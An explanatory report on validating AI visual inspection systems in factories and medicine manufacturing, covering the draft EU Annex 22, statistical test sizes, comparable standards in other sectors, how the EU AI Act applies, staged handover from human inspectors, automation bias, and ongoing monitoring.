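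The draft sets no numerical limit. It lists measures a factory might use, including sensitivity (the detection rate), specificity (the share of good parts accepted), accuracy and F1. Accuracy would be a poor choice when defects are rare.

Each subgroup must contain enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", which the draft leaves the factory to define. To show a miss rate of at most 1% for each of five defect types, a factory using the zero-miss rule would need 299 defective parts of each type, or 1,495 in total.

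The factory also has to make sure the labels are correct, for example by having several experts judge each item independently or by using laboratory tests. Otherwise, defective parts that the old inspectors overlooked would count as good, as happened with the laser power-meter sensors. The draft advises against generating test data artificially, so a factory that adds simulated defects to its test would have to justify them fully.

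The rules on keeping test data independent are stricter than those in most published research. If the test data comes from the same pool as the training data, developers must never have had access to it. The factory must restrict access to the test data, keep no copies elsewhere and record each test that uses it. Someone who may have seen the test data can help train the same model only alongside a colleague who has not.

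The separation also applies to physical objects, so a new photograph of a vial that engineers used in training is generally not valid test data. Virkkunen and colleagues' weld test would probably fail this requirement, because its cracks were versions of the ones used in training.

Because passing the numerical criteria is not enough, the factory also reviews which image features led to each decision, for example with heat maps. This review could expose a model that rejects a cracked part only because of a harmless reflection beside the crack.

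A factory may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. This monitoring seems important because, in the pilot on Silverline's kitchen-hood line, operators looked at the product far less often once a model was helping them.

Reviewing outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems from written reports. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months of results showed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the site with no high-risk ratings did packaging, and the tool gave low ratings to reports that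 lacked familiar words such as "sterile". An inspection model moved to a second factory could similarly miss a kind of defect that the first factory never had.

### Excluded models and undecided parts

The draft covers only static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use. This would rule out a detector that updates its standard for a good part from each week's production, and that could therefore gradually come to accept a growing burr. The factory could still retrain a model offline, but it would have to assess whether the new version needs a full retest and justify skipping one.

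The model must also be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Two photographs of the same vial are different inputs, so a station can meet this requirement and still classify the vial differently when a particle moves. A PatchCore model with a fixed memory bank should qualify, but some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change a score slightly and reverse the result for a part very close to the threshold. Engineers can usually prevent this with software settings that fix the order.

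Generative AI and large language models are excluded from critical uses. This would probably rule out a vision-language model that inspects vials by writing a description of each one, even if its operators set it to give the same answer every time. In non-critical uses, a qualified person must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

The draft suggests that the factory consider having the model mark a part as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. A one-class detector doesn't produce a confidence score in the usual sense, so engineers would have to choose a band of anomaly scores around the threshold and send parts in that band to an inspector.

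The test plan has to state how to count parts the model marks as undecided. Suppose a model rejects 90 of 100 defective vials, accepts two and marks eight as undecided. Its miss rate is 2% of all the defective vials, or 2.2% of those it accepted or rejected. If an inspector then misses 15% of the undecided ones, the model and inspector together miss 3.2%. A factory that reported only the model's misses could lower its reported miss rate just by having the model mark more vials as undecided.

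An undecided category also does not help with a defect that is not visible in the image, because the model will accept the part with high confidence.

### The "no decrease" rule

The draft requires acceptance criteria "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces", so the factory has to know how well its inspectors perform before it can set the criteria for a model.

The EU's GMP annex on sterile products, whose current version took effect in August 2023, already requires automated inspection to detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection. The Knapp test is one established way to compare the two. Annex 22 would extend the principle to other critical uses of AI in medicine manufacturing.

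#### How a worse system can pass

Like the Knapp test, the rule can preserve a poor baseline. A model as error-prone as the nuclear weapons inspectors in See's experiment would satisfy it, even though defective parts would ship at a rate of about 2,330 ppm if 1% of incoming parts were defective.

Worse inspectors also make the criteria easier to meet. A speaker from the equipment maker Körber raised a similar problem in EMA's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024). Engineers sometimes set acceptance limits for a production step at a multiple of the variation in past data, which gives the most variable processes the widest limits. Körber proposed deriving the limits from the specification of the final product instead. A factory could similarly derive its inspection criteria from the defect rate it can accept in shipped products.

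Equal averages can hide a worse result on critical defects, as in this invented test:

| Severity class | Defective parts tested | Inspectors' misses | Model's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 | 1 (5%) | 6 (30%) |
| Major | 80 | 12 (15%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Minor | 100 | 17 (17%) | 8 (8%) |
| All | 200 | 30 (15%) | 24 (12%) |

The model misses fewer defects overall than the inspectors do, but six times as many critical ones. The draft allows separate criteria for each subgroup, but its "no decrease" clause does not explicitly require the model to match the inspectors in every subgroup. A manufacturer should require this at least for each severity class. Checking it would take a test with more critical defects than this one, because one miss in 20 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 22%.

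A model that misses more defects than human inspectors can also pass by chance. If inspectors miss 15% of defects and the factory allows a model 15 misses in a test with 100 defects, a model with a true miss rate of 20% has about a 13% chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the model's miss rate is no higher than 15%, the factory could allow at most eight misses. This limit assumes the inspectors' miss rate is exactly 15%, but that figure is also an estimate.

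The result also depends on how the factory measures its inspectors. Inspectors miss more defects when defects are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the same model could fail against a baseline measured on a test batch that is half defective but pass against one measured in ordinary production. The production baseline is closer to the actual performance of the process being replaced, but it is much harder to measure.

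A model that matches one inspector's detection rate on listed defects could still leave the factory worse off if two people currently check every part, or if an inspector often reports problems that are not on the defect list.

#### The case for the rule

The rule is practical as a minimum because it compares a model with the existing process, which works for any type of defect. Regulators could hardly set one miss rate that suits glass fragments in vials, chipped tablets and crooked labels. The comparison also requires factories to measure how well their existing inspection works, which they may never have done before.

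A strict fixed limit could also keep a worse system in use. Suppose 1% of parts are defective, inspectors miss 15% of the defective parts, and a model misses 5%. Replacing the inspectors with the model would cut missed defective parts from 1,500 to 500 per million parts. A rule requiring a miss rate of 1% or lower before any change would block the model and leave the number at 1,500.

The rule's weaknesses are mostly a reason to add to it. A manufacturer can require the model to match the inspectors in each severity class and also set an absolute limit for critical defects. If neither the inspectors nor the model meets that limit, the factory needs a better process or an additional check, such as a leak test.

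### Requirements in other sectors

US medicine regulations allow automatic equipment if the manufacturer routinely checks it under a written programme that assures proper performance, but they set no error rate for it. Chapter 790 of the US Pharmacopeia, which covers visible particles in injections, sets a numerical standard for the finished batch. After inspecting every container, the manufacturer draws a sample using an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 0.65%. For a batch of 20,000 vials, the manufacturer samples 315 under the usual plan and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. A batch in which 1% of vials contain visible particles would pass about 90% of the time.

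This check does not measure the miss rate either, so a factory whose process produces very few particles could pass with a poor inspection system. The Pharmacopeia's guidance chapter 1790 gives typical AQLs of 0.01% to 0.1% for critical defects, 0.1% to 0.65% for major ones and 1% to 4% for minor ones.

The car industry comes closer to setting error limits for the inspection itself. Its quality standard, IATF 16949, requires a statistical study of each type of inspection system in the factory's control plan. The criteria come from reference manuals unless the customer approves others. Under the widely used manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group, an inspector is acceptable with a miss rate of up to 2% and a false alarm rate of up to 5%, and marginal with a miss rate of up to 5% and a false alarm rate of up to 10%.

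The hypothetical Model A has a 2% miss rate and ships 204 defective parts per million when 1% of incoming parts are defective. The usual studies are also too small to prove a miss rate that low. In a study of 50 parts, 16 of them defective, an inspector might judge each part three times and never miss a defect. That result would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 17% on other defective parts, because judging the same parts again doesn't test the inspector on new defects.

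Nuclear plants qualify the procedure, the equipment and the people who use them. In the United States, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code requires a demonstration on test pieces before anyone inspects a reactor's pipe welds with ultrasound. In one standard test, a candidate must find at least eight of ten flawed sections and wrongly report flaws in at most three of 20 sound ones. Finding eight of ten is consistent with a miss rate of up to 51%, so a pass alone is weak statistical evidence.

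The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) combines practical trials with a written technical justification, which uses physics and earlier evidence to explain why the inspection should find the flaws that matter. It leaves the required performance to be agreed for each case. In 2021 it published a recommended practice for systems that use machine learning. A technical justification could help a factory that has few defective parts to test on, for example by showing that its lighting reveals scratches in every direction.

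In aviation, the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A explains how to measure a probability of detection (POD) curve, but the flaw size an inspection must detect depends on how fast a crack would grow in the part. These nuclear and aviation methods mostly concern cracks in equipment already in service, so a factory can adopt their structure more easily than their limits.

| Text | Number set | What the number applies to |
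|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | None, but no worse than the replaced process | AI model |
| EU annex on sterile medicines | None, but no worse than manual inspection | Automated inspection |
| US medicine regulations | None | Automatic equipment |
| US Pharmacopeia, chapter 790 | AQL of 0.65% | Sample from the inspected batch |
| Car industry manual | Miss rate of 2%, false alarm rate of 5% | Inspector |
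| ASME code, one standard test | 8 of 10 flaws found, 3 false calls in 20 | Ultrasonic inspection of pipe welds |
| ENIQ method | None, agreed for each case | Whole inspection system |
| MIL-HDBK-1823A | None, depends on the part | Detectable flaw size |

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act imposes its main testing and documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Most factory inspection systems probably fall outside that category, even some that look for dangerous defects.

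An AI system can be high-risk as a product or as a safety component of one. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product-safety law listed in the EU AI Act must cover the product and require an outside body to assess it. Internal checks that depend on mandatory technical standards can also meet the assessment requirement. The listed laws cover machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, among other products, but not medicines. A model that inspects vials therefore does not become high-risk merely because the vials contain medicine.

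The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, clarified that a system used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A camera that checks the colour of appliance casings is clearly exempt. If the camera also detects people entering a robot cell and stops the robot, it performs a safety function for the machine. It would then be high-risk if the law also required an outside assessment.

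A camera that checks lift parts for cracks is harder to classify. The European Commission counts false negatives as a kind of failure, and a missed crack could injure someone. But the draft guidelines describe a safety component as part of the regulated product, and the camera stays in the factory when the lift leaves. On that reading, the camera is not a safety component of the lift.

The omnibus clause on dangerous failures does not repeat the condition that the system must be part of a product, so a regulator could argue that the clause also covers systems that are not. The Act's definition of a safety component still includes the condition, which makes the narrower reading more likely. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the omnibus became law, and a final version could address such cases.

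The European Commission explains that a system can also be high-risk if its use appears on a separate list, which includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An inspection station that rated individual inspectors could therefore be high-risk even if the products it checked posed little danger.

According to the European Parliament, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 December 2027 and to safety components of regulated products on 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to some products, including cars and aircraft. Where they do apply, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use, but it sets no maximum miss rate.

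## Validating in stages before inspectors are removed

Most standards leave the manufacturer to choose its tests, so it must also decide their order. A sensible approach is to start with cheap tests that cannot harm a customer and to keep inspectors in charge until the model has passed them.

Published protocols cover parts of such a sequence. The *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, sets out a life cycle for software that helps people read digital X-ray images. ASTM does not intend the guide for software that decides without human review, and notes that such software may need more tests. Posset and colleagues' guide to inspecting injectable medicines covers machines that decide alone, but mainly requires them to match human inspectors. *How AI vision systems can succeed with human input* (Bibireala, 2021)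 describes a three-step handover from inspectors to a model. Bibireala was an engineer at Landing AI, which sells inspection software.

The plan below combines these protocols with steps inferred from the evidence on sample sizes, distribution shift and human error. Its pass marks are for a hypothetical production line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them defective. One critical defect, a hairline crack, occurs in 10 parts per million. The system may miss at most 2% of cracks and at most 2% of all other defects.

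| Stage | Question | Result that permits the next stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set limits by severity class | What must the station achieve, and what do inspectors achieve now? | Approved limits for misses and false rejects | Established |
| 2. Freeze the model and threshold | What exactly is under test? | A recorded version, protected from changes | Established |
| 3. Test offline on later batches | Does the model work on parts made after its training images? | At most 3 misses in 149 defects | Separate test data established; later batches and pass mark inferred |
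| 4. Run known defects through the station | Does the whole station catch critical defects? | No misses in 149 cracked parts | Established for medicines; number of parts inferred |
| 5. Run in parallel with inspectors | Does the station work on ordinary production? | No misses in 149 confirmed defects, and false rejects within the limit | Vendor advice; pass mark inferred |
| 6. Let the model decide, with checks | Does it still work once its verdicts count? | At most 6 defects in 15,000 accepted parts, none critical | Partly established; pass mark inferred |
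| 7. Reduce the checking | How little checking still reveals a failure? | None, because some checks continue | Inferred |

### Limits, a frozen version and an offline test

ASTM advises measuring the existing inspection first and considering whether the manufacturing process is mature enough to avoid repeated requalification. If engineers plan to change a part's coating in three months, for example, they would do better to wait until after the change.

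ASTM's guide applies only to software whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. VDI's *Machine vision/industrial image processing* (2020), a German guideline on acceptance tests, likewise covers only systems with constant classification limits. The frozen version should also include the camera settings, the lighting and any written acceptance rules, because changing any of them can alter a verdict.

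Bibireala recommends retraining the model on cases where it disagrees with the inspectors. This is a good way to improve a model, but the retrained version has not passed any test. Under ASTM's rule, test data that leads to a change in the system moves to the training set, so the factory then needs new test parts. Engineers can avoid wasting test parts by first running the model informally alongside the inspectors, and starting formal tests only when they have stopped making changes.

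The offline test uses stored images, so it can expose an unsuitable model before anyone has to collect 149 cracked parts. The images should come from batches made after the training images were taken, because two of Pfab and Rothering's models exceeded their limit only on newer data.

The zero-miss rule requires a model to catch all 149 defects in a test to meet a 2% limit on its miss rate. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 47% chance of doing this once and an 11% chance of doing it three times in a row. The plan therefore applies the rule once to each class of defect and uses the offline test only to screen out bad models. The offline test allows three misses in 149 defects, so the 0.5% model passes 99% of the time and a model that misses 5% of defects passes 6% of the time.

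### Known defects in the real station

The line produces 149 defective parts in about 14,900, or a day and a half of production. Cracks occur at 10 ppm, so producing 149 cracked parts would take about 14.9 million parts, or four years. A run of 14,900 has about a one-in-seven chance of containing at least one cracked part, so the factory has to add known cracked parts.

ASTM's method for choosing the defects is to list the conditions that could make the software fail, then combine them systematically. In its X-ray example, two defect sizes, two levels of contrast, two positions in the image, two positions on the part and three kinds of background make 48 combinations for each defect type. With 149 cracks, the factory could cover each combination about three times.

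ASTM's table of sample sizes is insufficient for this plan because it stops at a detection rate of 97%, and the factory needs to show at least 98%. If software detects 97% of defects in a test, the table requires 461 defects to put the lower confidence limit at 95%.

The cracked parts should travel through the station at normal speed, mixed with good ones. This also tests the reject mechanism, since detecting a crack doesn't help if the air jet fails to push the part off the belt. Posset and colleagues include transport and ejection among the functions to check before measuring detection rates.

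Artificial defects need particular care with AI. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* gives the example of using matt plaster to imitate freeze-dried medicine, which has reflective crystals. A neural network trained on the imitations may learn to recognise the plaster instead of the defect. Older rule-based software is less prone to this because it measures simple features chosen by engineers, such as size and contrast.

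### The parallel run

In the parallel run, the model classifies every part, but inspectors make all the decisions without seeing its results. The software records each result against the part's serial number. The station must not divert parts the model rejects, or the inspectors would never examine them. When the model and an inspector disagree, a third person re-examines the part with a more sensitive method, without knowing which of them rejected it.

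A run on current production tests the model on the real mix of defects, which a collection of known defects cannot reproduce. *VDMA announces VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3* describes a related German guideline that discusses the advantages and disadvantages of acceptance tests with sample catalogues and with current production.

The 14,900 parts are enough only if someone finds every defect in them. If inspectors miss 15%, the line must make about 17,500 parts, 175 of them defective, for the inspectors to find 149. The results might then be:

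| Defective parts | Inspectors reject | Inspectors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model rejects | 149 | 20 |
| Model accepts | 0 | 6 |

The model catches all 149 defects that the inspectors found, and the re-examination confirms 20 more that only the model found. Both the model and the inspectors missed another six, so nobody knows about them. The model's true miss rate is 6 in 175, or 3.4%, although it appears to be zero. The two-inspection estimate would also put the number of shared misses at zero. A slower, more sensitive test of parts that both accepted could find these defects, but only about one part in 2,900 would have one. A better precaution is to include faint defects in the earlier trial with known defects.

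A day and a half of production is also too short. If most of the 149 defects came from one worn tool, they would show little about how well the system detects other defects. The run should last several weeks and include every shift, every supplier and at least one cleaning of the lenses. A run that long will also measure the false reject rate precisely, since even 14,900 parts are enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

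Adding a few known defective parts without telling the inspectors would measure their own miss rate under production conditions, for comparison with the model's.

### How a visible verdict weakens an inspector

In Bibireala's second step, the model proposes a verdict and a person makes the final decision. This provides weaker evidence than a blind parallel run because the person's judgement is no longer independent of the model's. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions and discount evidence against them, a tendency known as automation bias.

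*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the second experiment, 30 people judged pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars, one of which might have a small fracture. Before each picture, they saw a verdict, presented as an AI's, on whether there was a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves to control the errors.

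| Verdict on a faulty mould | Missed by people without boxes | Missed by people with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty", box on the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Okay", no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |

(Without boxes, the first two rows are the same condition, and the small difference between them is probably chance.)

When the box was correct, people missed almost no faults. When it was on the wrong bar, they searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, down from 75%. People did worst without boxes when the AI had wrongly declared the mould okay, which is the situation an inspector faces when checking accepted parts.

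If an inspector missed 43% of the 200 defective parts that Model A accepts per million, 86 would ship, compared with 30 at a miss rate of 15%. The chocolate figures may not apply to trained inspectors, since the participants came from a university's pool of volunteers. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how many faults people would have missed on their own. On the other hand, the simulated AI was often wrong, and Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on aids that were usually right, as a good factory model would be.

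Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead experienced people too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

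Factory workers resisted the AI's wrong verdicts much better in a Siemens experiment. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 48 workers judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Some workers saw only a quality score from a real model, while the others also saw a heatmap of the areas the model flagged as suspicious.

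| | Defects detected | Wrong model verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.9% | – |
| Workers with score | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.9% |

The published accuracy figures imply that the model made only five errors (two misses and three false rejects), so the last column depends on very few pictures. Workers who saw only the score corrected most of these errors but detected fewer defects than the model would have alone, because they also overruled many of its correct verdicts. Heatmaps prevented most of that loss, so they are useful for reviewing rejected parts, provided reviewers know a heatmap can point to the wrong place.

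Too many false alarms can also make people dismiss real defects. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids*, seven testers first inspected ten images unaided and found 20 critical defects. They then reviewed only the 214 areas an AI had highlighted. They confirmed 17 defects, three of them new, but dismissed six that the unaided inspection had classed as critical. The paper suggests that reviewing so many areas may have tired them.

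According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A factory can measure it by giving inspectors parts known to be defective, showing a false "OK" on the screen, and counting how many they catch.

### Letting the model decide

After the parallel run, the model can start making decisions while people check the rejected parts, the uncertain ones and a random sample of the accepted ones. Bibireala's last step also leaves difficult cases to people, but it doesn't include a sample of accepted parts.

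Reviewing rejected parts recovers good ones and shows whether false rejects are rising, but it cannot reduce misses, which are all among the accepted parts. Sending uncertain parts to a person can prevent some misses, but only when the defective part's score is close to the threshold.

The only remaining test is the audit of accepted parts, which is weak unless the sample is very large. The table shows the 95% upper confidence limit on the shipped defect rate when the audit finds no defects.

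| Accepted parts audited, none defective | Upper limit on shipped defect rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 ppm |
| 15,000 | 200 ppm |
| 300,000 | 10 ppm |

On this line, 1,000 ppm corresponds to a miss rate of nearly 10%, so a clean audit of 3,000 parts cannot show that the model meets its 2% limit. A clean audit is also an unfair pass mark, because Model A, which is exactly at the limit and ships 204 ppm, would have one only 54% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor catches every defect. If the auditor misses half of them, the upper bound from a clean audit of 3,000 parts doubles to about 2,000 ppm.

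The plan therefore calls for auditing 1,000 accepted parts a day for 15 days and allows up to six defects. Model A would pass 96% of the time, a model that misses 5% would pass 36% of the time, and one that misses 10% would pass less than 1% of the time. Any crack among the 15,000 parts stops the handover. At a 2% miss rate, cracks should reach customers at 0.2 ppm, so finding even one would strongly suggest a problem.

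Auditors should not see the model's verdicts. They could also judge the accepted parts mixed with the day's rejects. With Model A, this would raise the share of defective parts they see from 0.02% to about 8%, which should reduce misses caused by defects being rare. If an auditor accepts a part that the model rejected, someone else should examine it before it ships.

A second sample could concentrate on accepted parts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose this group contains 5% of accepted parts and 60% of the missed defects. An auditor would then find 12 times as many defects per part as in a random sample. But this sample would never include a defect that scored far below the threshold, so the random sample has to continue.

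If the audit succeeds, the factory can reduce it to perhaps 300 parts a day, which is enough to notice a breakdown. If the miss rate jumped to 50%, about 5,000 defective parts per million would ship, and a reliable auditor would have a 95% chance of finding a defect within two days. A rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% could go unnoticed for months.

### Checks that continue afterwards

The most established ongoing check is running known defective parts through the station. The European rules on sterile medicines, as quoted in PDA Letter, require this "prior to start up and at regular intervals throughout the batch". *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* reports that manufacturers typically test before and after each batch, because interrupting production to test risks mixing test units with real ones. It recommends extra tests after maintenance, a restart or suspected drift. ASTM's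 example uses a reference part at the start and end of each shift.

These tests show that the lamps, cameras and software still work as they did. They do not measure the miss rate, since the station inspects the same few parts every time. Some challenge parts should score close to the reject threshold, and the factory should record scores as well as verdicts, because the station may still reject obvious defects after a lamp starts to fail. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the failing lamp lowers every score by 1. An obvious defect that used to score 6 now scores 5, and the test still succeeds. A faint defect that used to score 2.5 now scores 1.5, and the station accepts it.

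When a test fails, every part made since the last successful test is suspect. With one test per eight-hour shift, that is about 3,300 parts on this line. The factory should hold each shift's parts until the end-of-shift test succeeds.

Between tests, software can track image brightness, sharpness and part position, along with the scores of accepted parts. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would require this kind of monitoring for medicines. An alarm on the reject rate also helps, but it catches only large failures. Model A rejects about 197 of 10,000 parts a day, and chance alone would rarely bring that below 155. If its miss rate rose to 50%, it would reject about 149, and an alarm set at that level would probably sound. If the miss rate rose to 10%, it would reject 189, which is within normal daily variation.

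Engineers need to decide whether to retest after any change to the model, the station or the product. ASTM distinguishes between verifying performance after maintenance and fully requalifying the system after a significant change. After a lamp is replaced, engineers can rerun the 149 cracked parts, because the frozen model was not trained on them. A retrained model should go back to the offline test, with new cracked parts if the old ones influenced the retraining. ASTM's *Revision of E3327/E3327M-21 Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control* (2024) is a project to extend the guide from X-rays to digital data from all test methods.

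The factory should also decide in advance when people will take over inspection again. The triggers below are inferred from the kinds of failure each check can reveal.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The station accepts a defective challenge part | Hold all parts since the last successful test and inspect them by hand |
| Brightness or part position leaves the tested range | Inspect by hand until engineers restore it and the challenge parts pass |
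| The reject rate leaves its usual range in either direction | Examine samples of accepted and rejected parts the same day |
| An auditor or customer finds a critical defect the model accepted | Inspect by hand for that defect until the station passes a new trial |

Manual inspection is possible only if trained inspectors are available. For medicine vials, Posset and colleagues recommend about 10 seconds per vial and no more than four hours of inspection per person per day. At that pace, inspecting 10,000 parts takes nearly 28 hours, which is a day's work for seven inspectors. They also recommend requalifying inspectors at least every 12 months and requiring them to find every critical defect when they first qualify. A factory that has moved its inspectors to other jobs therefore has to keep at least seven of them qualified, or accept that shipments will stop if the station fails.

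### Whether to keep some inspectors permanently

Inspectors can notice defects that nobody listed, and their audits provide the only regular information about what the model misses in real production. Auditing also keeps them in practice for when the station fails. Some experimental evidence supports combining people and machines. *Evaluation of best system performance* compared people working alone, a computer that searched while people decided, and a system in which people and the computer shared both tasks. The shared system performed best.

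Los Alamos made a similar choice for its metal parts. The software in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* replaced the laboratory's manual workflow, but inspectors still make the final decision on each part. This arrangement suits a laboratory that makes specialised parts in small numbers, often with changing designs. Having inspectors review every part would cost far more on a line that makes 10,000 parts a day.

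The case against keeping inspectors is that a person beside a good model may add little or do harm. The Siemens workers who saw only a score detected fewer defects than the model did alone. An auditor who checks 300 of Model A's accepted parts a day would see one defective part about every 16 days, and people are poor at finding defects that rare. Managers might also rely on the inspector to catch what the model misses, and put off buying a leak test or a second camera that would catch more.

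These objections apply mainly to inspectors who watch the model's verdicts all day, and less to a small team that audits parts blind, settles disagreements and investigates anything unusual. Auditing 300 parts a day at 10 seconds each takes about 50 minutes, which is a modest amount of time where a missed defect could injure someone. Where every likely defect is minor, or a later electrical test would catch it, a factory could reasonably end the audits and keep only the challenge parts, the automatic monitoring and a plan for bringing inspectors back.
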